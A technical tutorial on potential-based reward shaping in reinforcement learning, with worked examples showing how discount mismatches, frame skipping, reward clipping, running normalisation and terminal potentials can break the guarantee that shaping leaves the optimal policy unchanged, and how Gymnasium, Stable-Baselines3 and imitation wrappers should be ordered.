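# Implementing and testing potential-based reward shaping so that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged

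## What the shaping guarantee says and what the code must keep

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. Reward shaping adds extra reward during training so that the agent has something to learn from while the task's own reward is rare or comes late. For example, a robot arm that is rewarded only when a part drops into a slot may take a very long time to get any reward, and a small bonus for bringing the part closer gives it feedback early on. But the agent learns to maximise all the reward it gets, including the bonus, and the behaviour that collects the most bonus may differ from the behaviour that does the task.

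Potential-based reward shaping restricts the form of the bonus. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and the bonus for a move is the discounted change in potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that, under mild conditions, a bonus of this form leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged whatever potentials the designer chooses. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit a similar result to Porteus, who in 1975 called it the transformation method, and trace the idea of shaping to Skinner's work with animals in the 1930s.

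The proof concerns a sum over a whole episode, but a training program rarely computes that sum in one place. One piece of code adds the bonus, another clips rewards, the simulator resets itself, and the learner applies the discount. Any of these steps can drop or distort part of the sum without causing a crash.

### States, returns and potentials

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). R is the base reward, meaning the task's own reward without any shaping term.

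A reward t steps from now has weight γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The return of an episode is the weighted sum of its rewards, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + ⋯. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Most learning algorithms work with estimates of future return. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s under that policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. V* and Q* are these quantities for an optimal policy. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q*(s, a) in every state s. Learners usually estimate Q-values by bootstrapping, which means using their own estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come.

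The potential is a function Φ(s). The shaping term for a move from s to s′ is F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the shaped reward is the base reward plus F. If the code clips or scales the base reward first, it adds F to this processed base reward instead.

A three-state task can illustrate all of this. Let γ = 0.9, and let states s0, s1 and s2 have potentials 2, 5 and 8. State s0 leads to s1, and s1 leads to s2. At s2 the agent can either finish, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode in a terminal state of potential 0, or return to s0, which gives no reward.

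| Move | Base reward | Shaping term F | Weight γ^t on the first pass | Weighted F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| s2 to the end | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 0.81 | −6.48 |
| s2 back to s0 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 8 = −6.2 | 0.81 | −5.022 |

On the finishing path, the weighted shaping terms add up to 2.5 + 1.98 − 6.48 = −2, which is −Φ(s0). The base return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the shaped return is 6.1. The reward log will show the agent losing 8 points from shaping at the moment of success, which offsets the bonuses it collected as the potential rose. Someone reading the log may mistake this loss for a bug.

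### Why the intermediate potentials cancel

The −2 is no accident of the numbers. Take any episode of T steps through states s_0, s_1, up to s_T (with an underscore, s_t means the state at time t, whichever state that is). The discounted sum of its shaping terms is:

```
  Σ γ^t F_t                                        t = 0 … T−1
= Σ γ^t [ γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ]                   write out F
= Σ γ^{t+1} Φ(s_{t+1})  −  Σ γ^t Φ(s_t)            split the sum
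= [ γΦ(s_1) + γ²Φ(s_2) + … + γ^T Φ(s_T) ]
  − [ Φ(s_0) + γΦ(s_1) + … + γ^{T−1} Φ(s_{T−1}) ]  list the terms
= γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)                              cancel
```

The potential of every state between the first and last appears twice in the sum, once when the agent enters the state and once when it leaves, with the same weight and opposite signs. These terms cancel, which is called telescoping, and leave only the boundary terms, γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The argument doesn't use probability, so the identity holds for every individual sequence of states, whether a good policy or a random one produced it.

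Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs* that for an episode that never ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to 0 if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s_0) is left. In the example, an agent that circles from s0 to s2 and back forever collects 2.5 + 1.98 − 5.022 = −0.542 in shaping on the first lap. Each further lap counts 0.9³ = 0.729 times as much as the one before, so the total is −0.542 / (1 − 0.729) = −2. Circling has a base return of 0, so its shaped return is −2. Shaping lowers the returns of finishing and circling by exactly 2 each, so the gap between them is still 8.1.

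### A bonus that does not cancel

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, heading for the goal earned the agent a reward, while heading away from it cost nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. This was the right solution to the problem as posed, because the agent earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

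A poorly chosen bonus can cause the same problem in the three-state task. Suppose the agent gets 3 points for each step up, from s0 to s1 and from s1 to s2, and loses nothing for going back. Finishing now has a return of 8.1 + 3 + 2.7 = 13.8. Circling forever gives 5.7 on the first lap and 5.7 / 0.271, or about 21.0, in total. The optimal policy for this reward therefore never finishes, and better training makes the agent circle more reliably.

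According to *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003), potentials have the advantage that no cycle through the states brings a net benefit from the shaping. This is exact without discounting, where every closed loop sums to zero. With γ below 1, a loop of k steps that starts and ends in s contributes (γ^k − 1)Φ(s), which has the opposite sign to Φ(s). If all three potentials in the example are lowered by 10, to −8, −5 and −2, and the terminal potential stays at 0, the first lap earns 2.168 in shaping, which looks like the bicycle fault. But circling for ever and finishing both gain 8 in total, so the agent has no reason to prefer the loop. A test that sums the shaping terms of one lap should therefore compare the result with (γ^k − 1)Φ(s), not with zero.

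### The 1999 theorem

The sufficiency half of Ng and colleagues' theorem is the useful one for a programmer. If the shaping reward F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the shaped task and the base task have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities and base reward. This property is called policy invariance.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, sets out the proof through the equation that optimal Q-values satisfy. E stands for the average over next states:

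```
Q*(s,a)        = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′,a′) ]
Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]
```

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the upper line, then adding γΦ(s′) outside the maximum and subtracting it inside, gives the lower line. This is the same kind of equation with the shaped reward in place of R, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the optimal Q-value of the shaped task. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, the shift depends only on the state, so it moves all actions in a given state by the same amount and the best one stays the best. At s2 in the example, finishing has a Q-value of 10 and returning has 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Shaping lowers both by Φ(s2) = 8, to 2 and −0.71, so finishing still leads by 2.71.

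The undiscounted case, γ = 1, needs extra conditions, because nothing makes a distant potential fade. Klassen lists them. There must be an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns nothing more; every policy must reach that state with probability 1; and for the Q-value shift to be exactly −Φ(s) the absorbing state must have potential 0. (The 1999 paper writes s0 for the absorbing state, which is a trap for readers used to s0 as the start.)

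The other half of the theorem, necessity, is easy to overstate. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates it in an appendix: if F does not have the potential form, then there exist transition probabilities and a base reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the base task. The task at hand may not be such a task. The 1999 abstract includes the reservation "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

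The original proof that potentials give the only safe additive bonus assumes complete ignorance of the dynamics, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues observe that designers usually know more. In a grid world, for example, they may be unsure where the walls are but certain that the agent cannot jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues later proved that bounded potentials remain the only safe additive bonus under a much weaker assumption: wherever a state can lead to two different next states, two different actions could produce them. When one particular task is fixed and known, more reward changes are safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task, and potential shaping accounts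 for only some of them.

Correct final behaviour is weak evidence that the shaping code is correct, because a bug that breaks the form of F removes the general guarantee but may still leave the agent with the right policy. In the three-state task, the two actions at s2 differ in value by 2.71, so a small error will not change the agent's behaviour. The same error could reverse the decision in a task where the two values are closer.

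### Three strengths of invariance

People use "invariant" for at least three different properties, which need different tests.

The shaped return of an episode minus its unshaped return equals the boundary terms, γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). One logged episode, even from an untrained agent, is enough to check this up to rounding error.

Policy invariance also requires that the shift in return not depend on what the agent does. No policy can influence where an episode starts, so −Φ(s_0) is harmless. The other boundary term is harmless only if it vanishes, either because the episode never ends or because the terminal potential is 0. Suppose the code gave the finished state in the example a potential of 8. The shaped and unshaped returns would still differ by exactly the boundary terms, so a test that checks only this difference would pass. But shaping would add 3.832 to the return for finishing, while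 still subtracting 2 from the return for circling. The error favours the right action in this task, but it could favour the wrong one if the terminal state were bad.

When potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, it also preserves how far every other policy falls short of it. The notes *Reward Shaping* prove by backward induction that the value of every policy shifts by −Φ(s), so a policy that falls 0.3 short on the shaped task also falls 0.3 short on the real one. This is reassuring because trained agents seldom reach the optimum. Doubling every reward also keeps the optimal policies, but it doubles each policy's shortfall and fails any test that checks whether returns shift by −Φ(s).

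Wiewiora proved that a learner with a table of Q-values that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s), provided that both see the same sequence of experiences. Policy invariance alone doesn't imply this, because two learners can approach the same optimal policy through different updates.

None of the three implies that shaping speeds up learning. Ng and colleagues did report substantial reductions in learning time, but only for the potentials they tested, which were built from distances and subgoals. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can lead to poor learning performance. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates the question of whether a solution to the shaped task still solves the original from the question of whether the shaped task is easier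 to solve. Theory has established answers to the first but offers much less on the second. Slow learning with shaping therefore doesn't prove that the code is wrong, and faster learning may come from a bonus that has changed the task.

### What the code must keep

The derivation of the telescoping identity doubles as a specification, since each line of it relies on something that a program can get wrong.

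The γ inside the shaping term must equal the γ with which the learner discounts rewards, but the two are often set in different files. Suppose the learner uses 0.9 and the shaping code uses 1, so that F is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The terms on the finishing path become 3, 3 and −8, and their discounted sum is −0.78 instead of −2. Circling now gains about 3.10 instead of losing 2. If the reward for finishing is 10, the agent still finishes, because finishing is worth 7.32 after shaping and circling is worth 3.10. If the reward is 4, finishing is worth only 2.46 after shaping, so circling becomes the better policy, as in the bicycle example, even though finishing is worth 3.24 and circling 0 in the base task.

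The code must also evaluate Φ at the actual start and end states of each transition, and it must get the same value for a state when the agent arrives and when it leaves. If Φ(s1) is 5 on arrival and 6 on departure, the return contains an extra 0.9 × (5 − 6) = −0.9. This can happen when another component keeps rescaling the observations used to compute Φ, or when a simulator resets automatically and returns the first state of the next episode instead of the last state of the old one. A potential that changes during training causes the same problem, and Bahrpeyma stresses that the classical guarantee is for a fixed potential.

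The code must distinguish termination, where the task itself ends the episode, from truncation, where an outside limit such as a time limit cuts it off. The potential at the last state needs different treatment in each case. The code must also include the last shaping term. On the finishing path that term is −8, and without it the shaping adds 4.48 to the return instead of subtracting 2.

Finally, the code must not apply a nonlinear step after adding the shaping term to the base reward. The potentials cancel because each enters the return twice at the same size, and clipping or running normalisation of the shaped reward changes the two copies by different amounts. Multiplying all shaped rewards by one fixed positive constant is safe because it scales every return equally. Clipping should be applied to the base reward before the shaping term is added, but the guarantee then covers the clipped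 task, whose optimal policies may differ from the original's.

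## Clip and normalise the task reward first, then add the shaping term

Adding the shaping term should be the last thing the code does to the reward. Many training programs repeat each action for several frames of the simulator and add up the rewards, then clip or rescale the total. All of this should happen to the base reward alone. The code then adds the shaping term and hands the result to the learner without further changes:

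```
s = reset()
phi = potential(s)

for each decision, until the episode ends:
    a = choose_action(s)
    base = 0
    for up to k frames, stopping if the episode ends:
        s_next, r, terminated, truncated = simulator.step(a)
        base = base + r
    processed = clip(base, -1, 1)              # or base / constant
    phi_next = 0 if terminated else potential(s_next)
    shaped = processed + gamma * phi_next - phi
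    learner.observe(s, a, shaped, s_next, terminated, truncated)
    s, phi = s_next, phi_next
```

`gamma` is the learner's discount factor. The loop computes each potential once and reuses it at the next decision, so the shaping terms for arriving at a state and leaving it use the same value.

Many projects spread these steps over wrappers, which are layers of code around the simulator that alter observations or rewards before the learner receives them. The wrapper closest to the simulator changes the reward first, so the shaping wrapper belongs outside the one that clips. Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks and wrappers, has a ClipReward wrapper that takes a lower and an upper limit, as the release notes in NewReleases' *github Farama-Foundation/Gymnasium v1.0.0* show.

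You cannot always leave out clipping and scaling. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained agents on seven simulated control problems and found that larger velocity penalties in the reward made training more likely to fail. They offer this as part of the reason reward clipping works in practice. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation, along with replay buffers and bootstrapped value estimates, among the parts of a modern training program under which the shaping guarantee must still hold.

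### Frame skipping

Consecutive simulator frames often differ very little, so many programs let the agent choose an action only every k frames. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* announced the MaxAndSkipObservation wrapper for this purpose, and NewReleases' *github Farama-Foundation/Gymnasium v1.3.0* lists a newer one, RepeatAction. Frame-skip wrappers usually sum the k frames' rewards without discounting, and the learner then applies γ once per decision, not once per frame.

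A shaping wrapper inside the frame skip produces one shaping term per frame, and the frame skip adds them up:

```
  Σ [ γΦ(s_{i+1}) − Φ(s_i) ]                                  i = 0 … k−1
= γΦ(s_k) − Φ(s_0)  −  (1 − γ) [ Φ(s_1) + … + Φ(s_{k−1}) ]
```

The first two terms on the lower line are the correct shaping term for the whole decision. The rest is an error that depends on which states the agent passed through between decisions.

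Suppose one decision in the three-state task lasts two frames and takes the agent from s0 through s1 to s2. A shaping wrapper outside the frame skip adds 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2. A wrapper inside it adds 2.5 + 2.2 = 4.7, which is too little by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The agent finishes on the next decision, which contributes −8, discounted to 0.9 × (−8) = −7.2, in both versions. The discounted shaping terms therefore sum to −2 with the wrapper outside and −2.5 with it inside.

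A discount factor closer to 1 makes the error per decision smaller, but more decisions count towards the return, so the problem remains. If the agent stays forever where the potential is Φ, the errors add up to −(k − 1)Φ for any γ below 1. With k = 4 frames per decision, staying at a potential of 8 lowers the return by 24, while staying at a potential of 2 lowers it by only 6, so the faulty shaping pushes the agent away from the states the designer marked as good. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the error rewards the agent for staying far from the goal.

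Shaping inside the frame skip is exact if the k-th root of γ is used as the per-frame discount, both in each shaping term and when summing the terms. Moving the shaping wrapper outside the frame skip is simpler.

### Clipping

Clipping replaces any reward above an upper limit by that limit, and any reward below a lower limit by the lower one. With limits of −1 and 1, the order of clipping and shaping decides which policy is optimal in the three-state task:

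| Move | Shaped reward, no clipping | Shape, then clip | Clip, then shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| s1 to s2 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| s2 to the end | 10 − 8 = 2 | 1 | 1 − 8 = −7 |
| s2 back to s0 | −6.2 | −1 | −6.2 |

If the code clips after shaping, finishing returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. One lap of the circle returns 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09, so circling for ever returns 1.09 / 0.271, or about 4.02. The optimal policy is then to circle for ever, although in the base task finishing returns 8.1 and circling returns 0.

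This happens because clipping takes 1.5 and 1.2 off the two bonuses for moving up but 5.2 off the penalty for going back. The agent keeps part of each bonus and receives only a fraction of the penalty, much like the agent on the bicycle, which received no penalty for riding away from the goal.

If the code clips the task reward before adding the shaping terms, the reward for finishing drops from 10 to 1 and the shaping terms stay the same. Finishing is then worth 0.81 − 2 = −1.19 and circling is worth −2. The difference is 0.81, the same as in the clipped task without shaping.

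Clipping does no harm before or after shaping if the limits are so wide that no shaped reward ever reaches them. A program that relies on this should count how often rewards are clipped, because a new potential or map can push a reward past the limit without any visible error.

Clipping the learner's temporal-difference errors is different from clipping its rewards. A temporal-difference error is the gap between the learner's value estimate and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, note that DQN, a deep Q-learning program for Atari games, clipped both rewards and errors to the range from −1 to 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that if the value estimate under shaping is V − Φ, the shaped error equals the unshaped error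 with estimate V. Clipping the errors then acts on the same numbers with or without shaping, unlike clipping the shaped rewards.

### The clipped task may be the wrong task

Even when clipping comes before shaping, the guarantee that the optimal policy is unchanged covers only the clipped task. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that clipping changes the objective and sometimes leads to qualitatively different behaviour. In Pong, clipping has no effect because every reward is already between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, which DQN's clipping reduced to 1. An agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often, whatever their original size.

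In the three-state task, clipping doesn't change the optimal policy because there is only one non-zero reward, so clipping 10 to 1 is the same as dividing by 10. If s0 also had an exit that gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, the agent should ignore it in the original task, since finishing at s2 is worth 8.1. After clipping, finishing at s2 is worth 0.81 and the exit is worth 1. Shaping changes these values to −1.19 and −1, so exiting is still optimal. The shaping has preserved the optimal policy of the clipped task, but that policy is wrong for the original task.

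No test of the shaping code can detect this, because the shaping code is correct. It takes an evaluation with the unclipped base reward.

### Dividing by a fixed number

Dividing by a fixed positive number is harmless in either order because rewards that differ only by such a factor rank policies the same way, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes. In the three-state task, finishing is worth 0.61 and circling −0.2 if the code adds shaping and then divides by 10, but −1.19 and −2 if it divides first. The gap is 0.81 either way, but dividing first makes the potentials ten times as large relative to the base reward. This doesn't affect the optimal policy, though it can affect how quickly the agent finds it.

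### Dividing by a running estimate

Most normalisation code divides by an estimate that changes as data comes in. Call the divisor at step t of an episode σ_t. If the code applies it to the shaped reward, each intermediate potential enters the sum once divided by σ_{t−1}, when the agent arrives, and once divided by σ_t, when it leaves. The two copies no longer cancel:

```
  Σ γ^t F_t / σ_t                                   t = 0 … T−1
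= γ^T Φ(s_T)/σ_{T−1}  −  Φ(s_0)/σ_0
  + Σ γ^t Φ(s_t) ( 1/σ_{t−1} − 1/σ_t )              t = 1 … T−1
```

If the divisors on the finishing path are 1, 2 and 4, the weighted shaping terms change from 2.5, 1.98 and −6.48 to 2.5, 0.99 and −1.62, and their sum changes from −2 to 1.87. The difference of 3.87 is the sum of the leftover terms, which are 0.9 × 5 × (1 − 1/2) = 2.25 at s1 and 0.81 × 8 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1.62 at s2.

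With positive potentials, a rising σ rewards the agent for passing through states of high potential and a falling σ penalises it, regardless of the task. A drifting divisor also distorts the base reward, by giving less weight to rewards that arrive when σ is larger, but only the shaping sum depends on large numbers cancelling. The amount left over when they don't fully cancel is proportional to the potentials, which may be far larger than the shaping terms in the log.

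The size of this error depends on how fast σ changes. With γ = 0.99 and a potential that stays at 8 throughout a long episode, the leftover terms sum to about 0.72/σ_0 if σ grows by 0.1% per step, and about 0.008/σ_0 if it grows by 0.001% per step. An estimate that weighs all past data equally changes quickly at the start of training and very little after millions of steps, so the error is largest when the agent is starting to learn.

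Khabibullaev and Dandekar applied this kind of normalisation to the shaped reward when training agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, on two grid-navigation tasks. They state that shaped and unshaped errors match exactly only if the reward is unnormalised, and that the match is approximate in their setting. On the task with lava, a potential based on shortest paths still led to faster learning than the unshaped reward. Their potentials start at −1 and reach 0 at the goal, which keeps the leftover terms small. All their runs used the same normalisation, so we cannot tell from the experiments how much normalising after shaping, rather than before, affected learning.

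### Subtracting the mean

Some normalisation code also subtracts a running mean from each reward, which can change the task even without shaping. Subtracting a fixed number m from every reward lowers the return of a T-step episode by m(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which depends on how long the episode lasts. For example, if the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, the mean is −1, so subtracting it makes every reward 0 and reaching the goal no longer improves the return.

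Shaping can create the same problem in a task that didn't have it. An agent that circles in the three-state task gets shaped rewards of 2.5, 2.2 and −6.2, whose mean is −0.5. Subtracting this mean adds 0.5 to every reward. If the reward for finishing is 4 instead of 10, the subtraction raises the shaped return of finishing from 1.24 to about 2.60 and that of circling from −2 to 3, which makes circling optimal. Without shaping, the circling agent's rewards would all be 0, and subtracting their mean would change nothing.

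*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential Φ = c/(γ − 1), because then γΦ − Φ = c. The shift is therefore harmless in a task that never ends, but it can change the optimal policy in a task with terminal states. Müller and Kudenko say that an earlier paper on constant reward shifts, by Sun and colleagues, left out the condition that the task never ends.

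The problem arises on the last step, where the correct shaping term is −Φ = c/(1 − γ), not c, because terminal states must have potential 0. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, that is 100 instead of 1. A program that must centre its rewards can therefore subtract m on ordinary steps and m/(1 − γ) on the step that ends the episode, but only if m is fixed. Every return then changes by the same amount, −m/(1 − γ). In the task that gives a reward of −1 per step, with γ = 0.9 and m = −1, the final reward becomes −1 + 10 = 9 and all the others become 0, so shorter episodes again have higher returns.

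### What Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 do

Gymnasium's NormalizeReward wrapper keeps a running total, which it multiplies by γ at each step before adding the new reward. It estimates the variance of this total and divides each reward by the square root of that variance plus a tiny constant. It does not subtract a mean, as a comment in the code confirms, although the description at the top of the source file says that it normalises rewards "to a mean and standard deviation". It doesn't clip rewards either. Setting `update_running_mean` to false freezes the variance estimate.

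The `gamma` argument of this wrapper affects only the estimate of the scale, so it can differ from the learner's discount factor. The discount factor in the shaping term has to match the learner's for the potentials to cancel.

The version for several simulators running in parallel uses one estimate for all of them, so what happens in one simulator changes the scale of rewards in the others. In the Gymnasium source, every call to its `normalize` method also updates the estimate unless the estimate is frozen, so a logging function or test that calls the method will alter the training rewards. The release notes for Gymnasium 1.3.0 include a fix to make the parallel version behave like the single one, but the development documentation still describes the single version as carrying its running total into the next episode unless the task itself ended the episode, and the parallel version as restarting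 the total after a reset. A project that needs reproducible scales should record the library version.

Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, has a similar wrapper called VecNormalize. It divides the reward by the estimated standard deviation of a running discounted total of rewards, without subtracting a mean. It then clips the result, by default to the range from −10 to 10 in release 2.2.1. Applying VecNormalize to shaped rewards therefore risks both a drifting scale and clipping after shaping. Setting `clip_reward` to a very large number removes only the clipping risk.

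Normalised rewards in sparse tasks can reach the limit of 10. Suppose a task gives a reward only at the goal, and a fraction p of all steps reach the goal. VecNormalize resets its running total at the end of each episode, so the total is non-zero only on those steps. Its standard deviation σ is then √(p(1 − p)) times the goal reward. After division by σ, the goal reward exceeds 10 if the agent reaches the goal less than about once in 100 steps. Designers often add shaping to such tasks. The shaping terms raise σ, so the limit takes effect less often on shaped rewards, but when it does, it clips the sum of the base reward and the shaping term.

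Shaping before normalising also changes the weight of the base reward. If the agent repeatedly finishes the three-state task, VecNormalize's running total goes through 0, 0 and 10 without shaping, and through 2.5, 4.45 and about 6.0 with it. The standard deviations of these totals are about 4.71 and 1.43, so the goal reward of 10 becomes about 2.1 in the unshaped run and 7.0 in the shaped run. Comparing the two runs therefore mixes the effect of shaping with the effect of reward scale, to which neural networks are sensitive.

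Lagom, a smaller library, divides rewards without subtracting the mean because, according to a warning in its source, subtraction would alter the shape of the reward and might harm performance. It also leaves the first reward unscaled to keep it from becoming too large. If that reward contains a shaping term, the jump in scale at the next step leaves a residue like the ones above.

### The imitation library's reversed order

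The imitation library is for learning reward functions from demonstrations or from comparisons between behaviours. It represents a reward function as a neural network, and its ShapedRewardNet wrapper adds a potential-based shaping term. According to the documentation, this wrapper must go directly on the raw reward network, and the code raises an error if the network already has a normalisation wrapper. Normalisation therefore comes after shaping, the reverse of the order that lets the shaping terms telescope.

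imitation's *Reward Networks* explains why. The library trains the reward network by gradient descent, and shaping takes part in that training, so it has to be differentiable and has to come first. Normalisation is useful only later, when the library uses the learned reward to train a policy. The order suits the learning of the reward function, and the cost arises when someone trains a policy on the shaped and normalised result.

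The library's normalisation wrapper, NormalizedRewardNet, subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation. By default, it updates these statistics each time it processes a reward. During policy training, the processed reward can therefore drift within an episode, and subtracting the mean can shift the return by an amount that depends on episode length. Passing `update_stats=False` stops the drift, but the wrapper still subtracts the mean.

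The remaining shift is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because it then changes every return by the same amount. The imitation library's tutorial *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari* fixes the length by restarting the game whenever it ends and cutting every episode at 100 steps. With frozen statistics, normalising after shaping only rescales and shifts the returns when episode length is fixed, but it can change which policy is best when episode length varies.

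The same tutorial uses a policy's learned value function as the potential. Its advice for serious training is to normalise both the reward network and the potential so that their values are on the same scale. But following this literally, by wrapping the reward network in NormalizedRewardNet and then shaping it with ShapedRewardNet, would trigger the error described above. To normalise first, a user can apply the normalised reward to the environment and then add the shaping in a separate environment wrapper. If the potential has its own running normalisation, its statistics should stay fixed during policy training, or a state's potential may change between the step that enters the state and the step that leaves it.

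### Choosing a remedy

If the size of the base reward is known in advance, it is best to divide that reward by a constant and then add the shaping term. The reward scale then stays fixed during training, and the optimal policies are those of the original task.

Scaling only the base reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation also keeps the shaping terms intact, but it works poorly on sparse tasks. If an agent first reaches the goal after 10,000 steps without reward, Gymnasium's wrapper turns the goal reward into about 100, whatever its original size, because the standard deviation of one non-zero value among n is about 1/√n of that value. The normalised goal reward then shrinks as successes become more common, while the shaping terms stay the same size. VecNormalize's clip would cap the first success at 10 without harming the shaping, since it would apply only to the base reward.

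In Stable-Baselines3 this order has a trap. VecNormalize normalises observations as well as rewards by default, so a shaping wrapper outside it would compute potentials from observations whose scale keeps changing. Two VecNormalize wrappers, one on each side of the shaping, avoid this:

```
venv = VecNormalize(venv, norm_obs=False, norm_reward=True)
venv = PotentialShaping(venv, potential, gamma)       # your own wrapper
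venv = VecNormalize(venv, norm_obs=True, norm_reward=False)
```

The easiest repair for an existing program that normalises after shaping is to collect data for a while, then freeze the statistics and train with a fixed divisor. VecNormalize has a single `training` flag for observations and rewards, so freezing one freezes the other unless they are in separate wrappers. The fixed scale may no longer suit the agent once it improves and its returns grow. Updating the estimate only between batches of experience is a compromise, but an episode that spans two batches then has one leftover term, at the state where the divisor changed. If σ goes from 1 to 2 while the agent is at s1, that term is 0.9 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.25.

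The potentials should be in the same units as the processed reward, whichever method the program uses to process it. In the clipping table, the goal reward is clipped to 1 but the potentials are still 2, 5 and 8, so finishing gives an immediate reward of −7 and going back gives −6.2. The optimal policy still finishes, but a learner that starts with all its values at 0 will at first estimate a higher value for going back. Müller and Kudenko derive a range for the potentials that avoids this. For a goal reward of 1, no other rewards and initial values of 0, every non-terminal potential should lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the potentials by 10 makes them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so finishing gives 0.2 and going back gives −0.62.

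Another approach leaves the rewards alone and normalises what the value network has to predict. Van Hasselt and colleagues developed a method of this kind called Pop-Art. It keeps a running mean μ and scale σ of the learner's targets, meaning the values that the network should output, and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the weights and bias of the network's last layer so that the unnormalised predictions stay exactly the same:

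```
new weights = (σ_old / σ_new) × old weights
new bias    = (σ_old × old bias + μ_old − μ_new) / σ_new
```

For example, with μ = 1 and σ = 2, a network output of 3 stands for a value of 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. If μ becomes 3 and σ becomes 4, the adjustment changes the output to 1, so the value is still 4 × 1 + 3 = 7.

With Pop-Art, the shaping terms still telescope because the targets use rewards in their original units. Subtracting a mean is safe because the network adds it back to each prediction. Pop-Art can also limit the size of the normalised targets without clipping. For example, if each new target has a weight of 1 in 10,000 in the running statistics, every normalised target lies between −100 and 100. In their Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues dropped reward clipping without lowering overall performance. Dropping it also removes the risk that the agent learns the clipped task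 instead of the real one. However, Pop-Art requires changing the learner, which is more work than reordering wrappers. Building the potential into the value function as an offset also requires changing the learner, but it removes the shaping term from the reward altogether.

Someone who has to keep normalisation after shaping can still bound the error it causes by logging σ at every step. The leftover terms in an episode cannot exceed the largest absolute potential times the sum of the absolute changes in 1/σ during that episode. With a largest absolute potential of 8 and divisors of 1, 2 and 4, the changes sum to 0.75 and the bound is 8 × 0.75 = 6, while the actual leftover is 3.87. If the bound is far smaller than the differences in return between competing policies, the error is unlikely to change which policy is best, provided that the code neither clips the shaped reward nor subtracts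 a mean. A return test on the rewards the learner receives will catch those two faults.

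## Terminal states, time limits and resets

The finished state in the three-state task has had a potential of 0 throughout, but most potential functions don't assign 0 to terminal states. A function that measures progress is usually highest at the goal, and a neural network rarely outputs exactly 0. The code must therefore set the potential to 0 when an episode really ends, which requires distinguishing a real end from a time limit or an automatic reset.

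### A potential on the goal can change which goal is best

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example of what happens when the potentials of terminal states are not overridden with 0. An agent in a state of potential 0 can move to either of two terminal states, g1 and g2. Moving to g1 gives a reward of 0, and moving to g2 gives a reward of 100, but g1 has a potential of 1,000 and g2 has a potential of 10. The shaped reward is therefore 1000γ for g1 and 100 + 10γ for g2, so the agent prefers g1 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

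The boundary term γ^T Φ(s_T) causes the problem because the agent chooses where the episode ends. Grześ fixes this by setting Φ = 0 for the state in which a trajectory stops, which makes the two moves worth 0 and 100 again.

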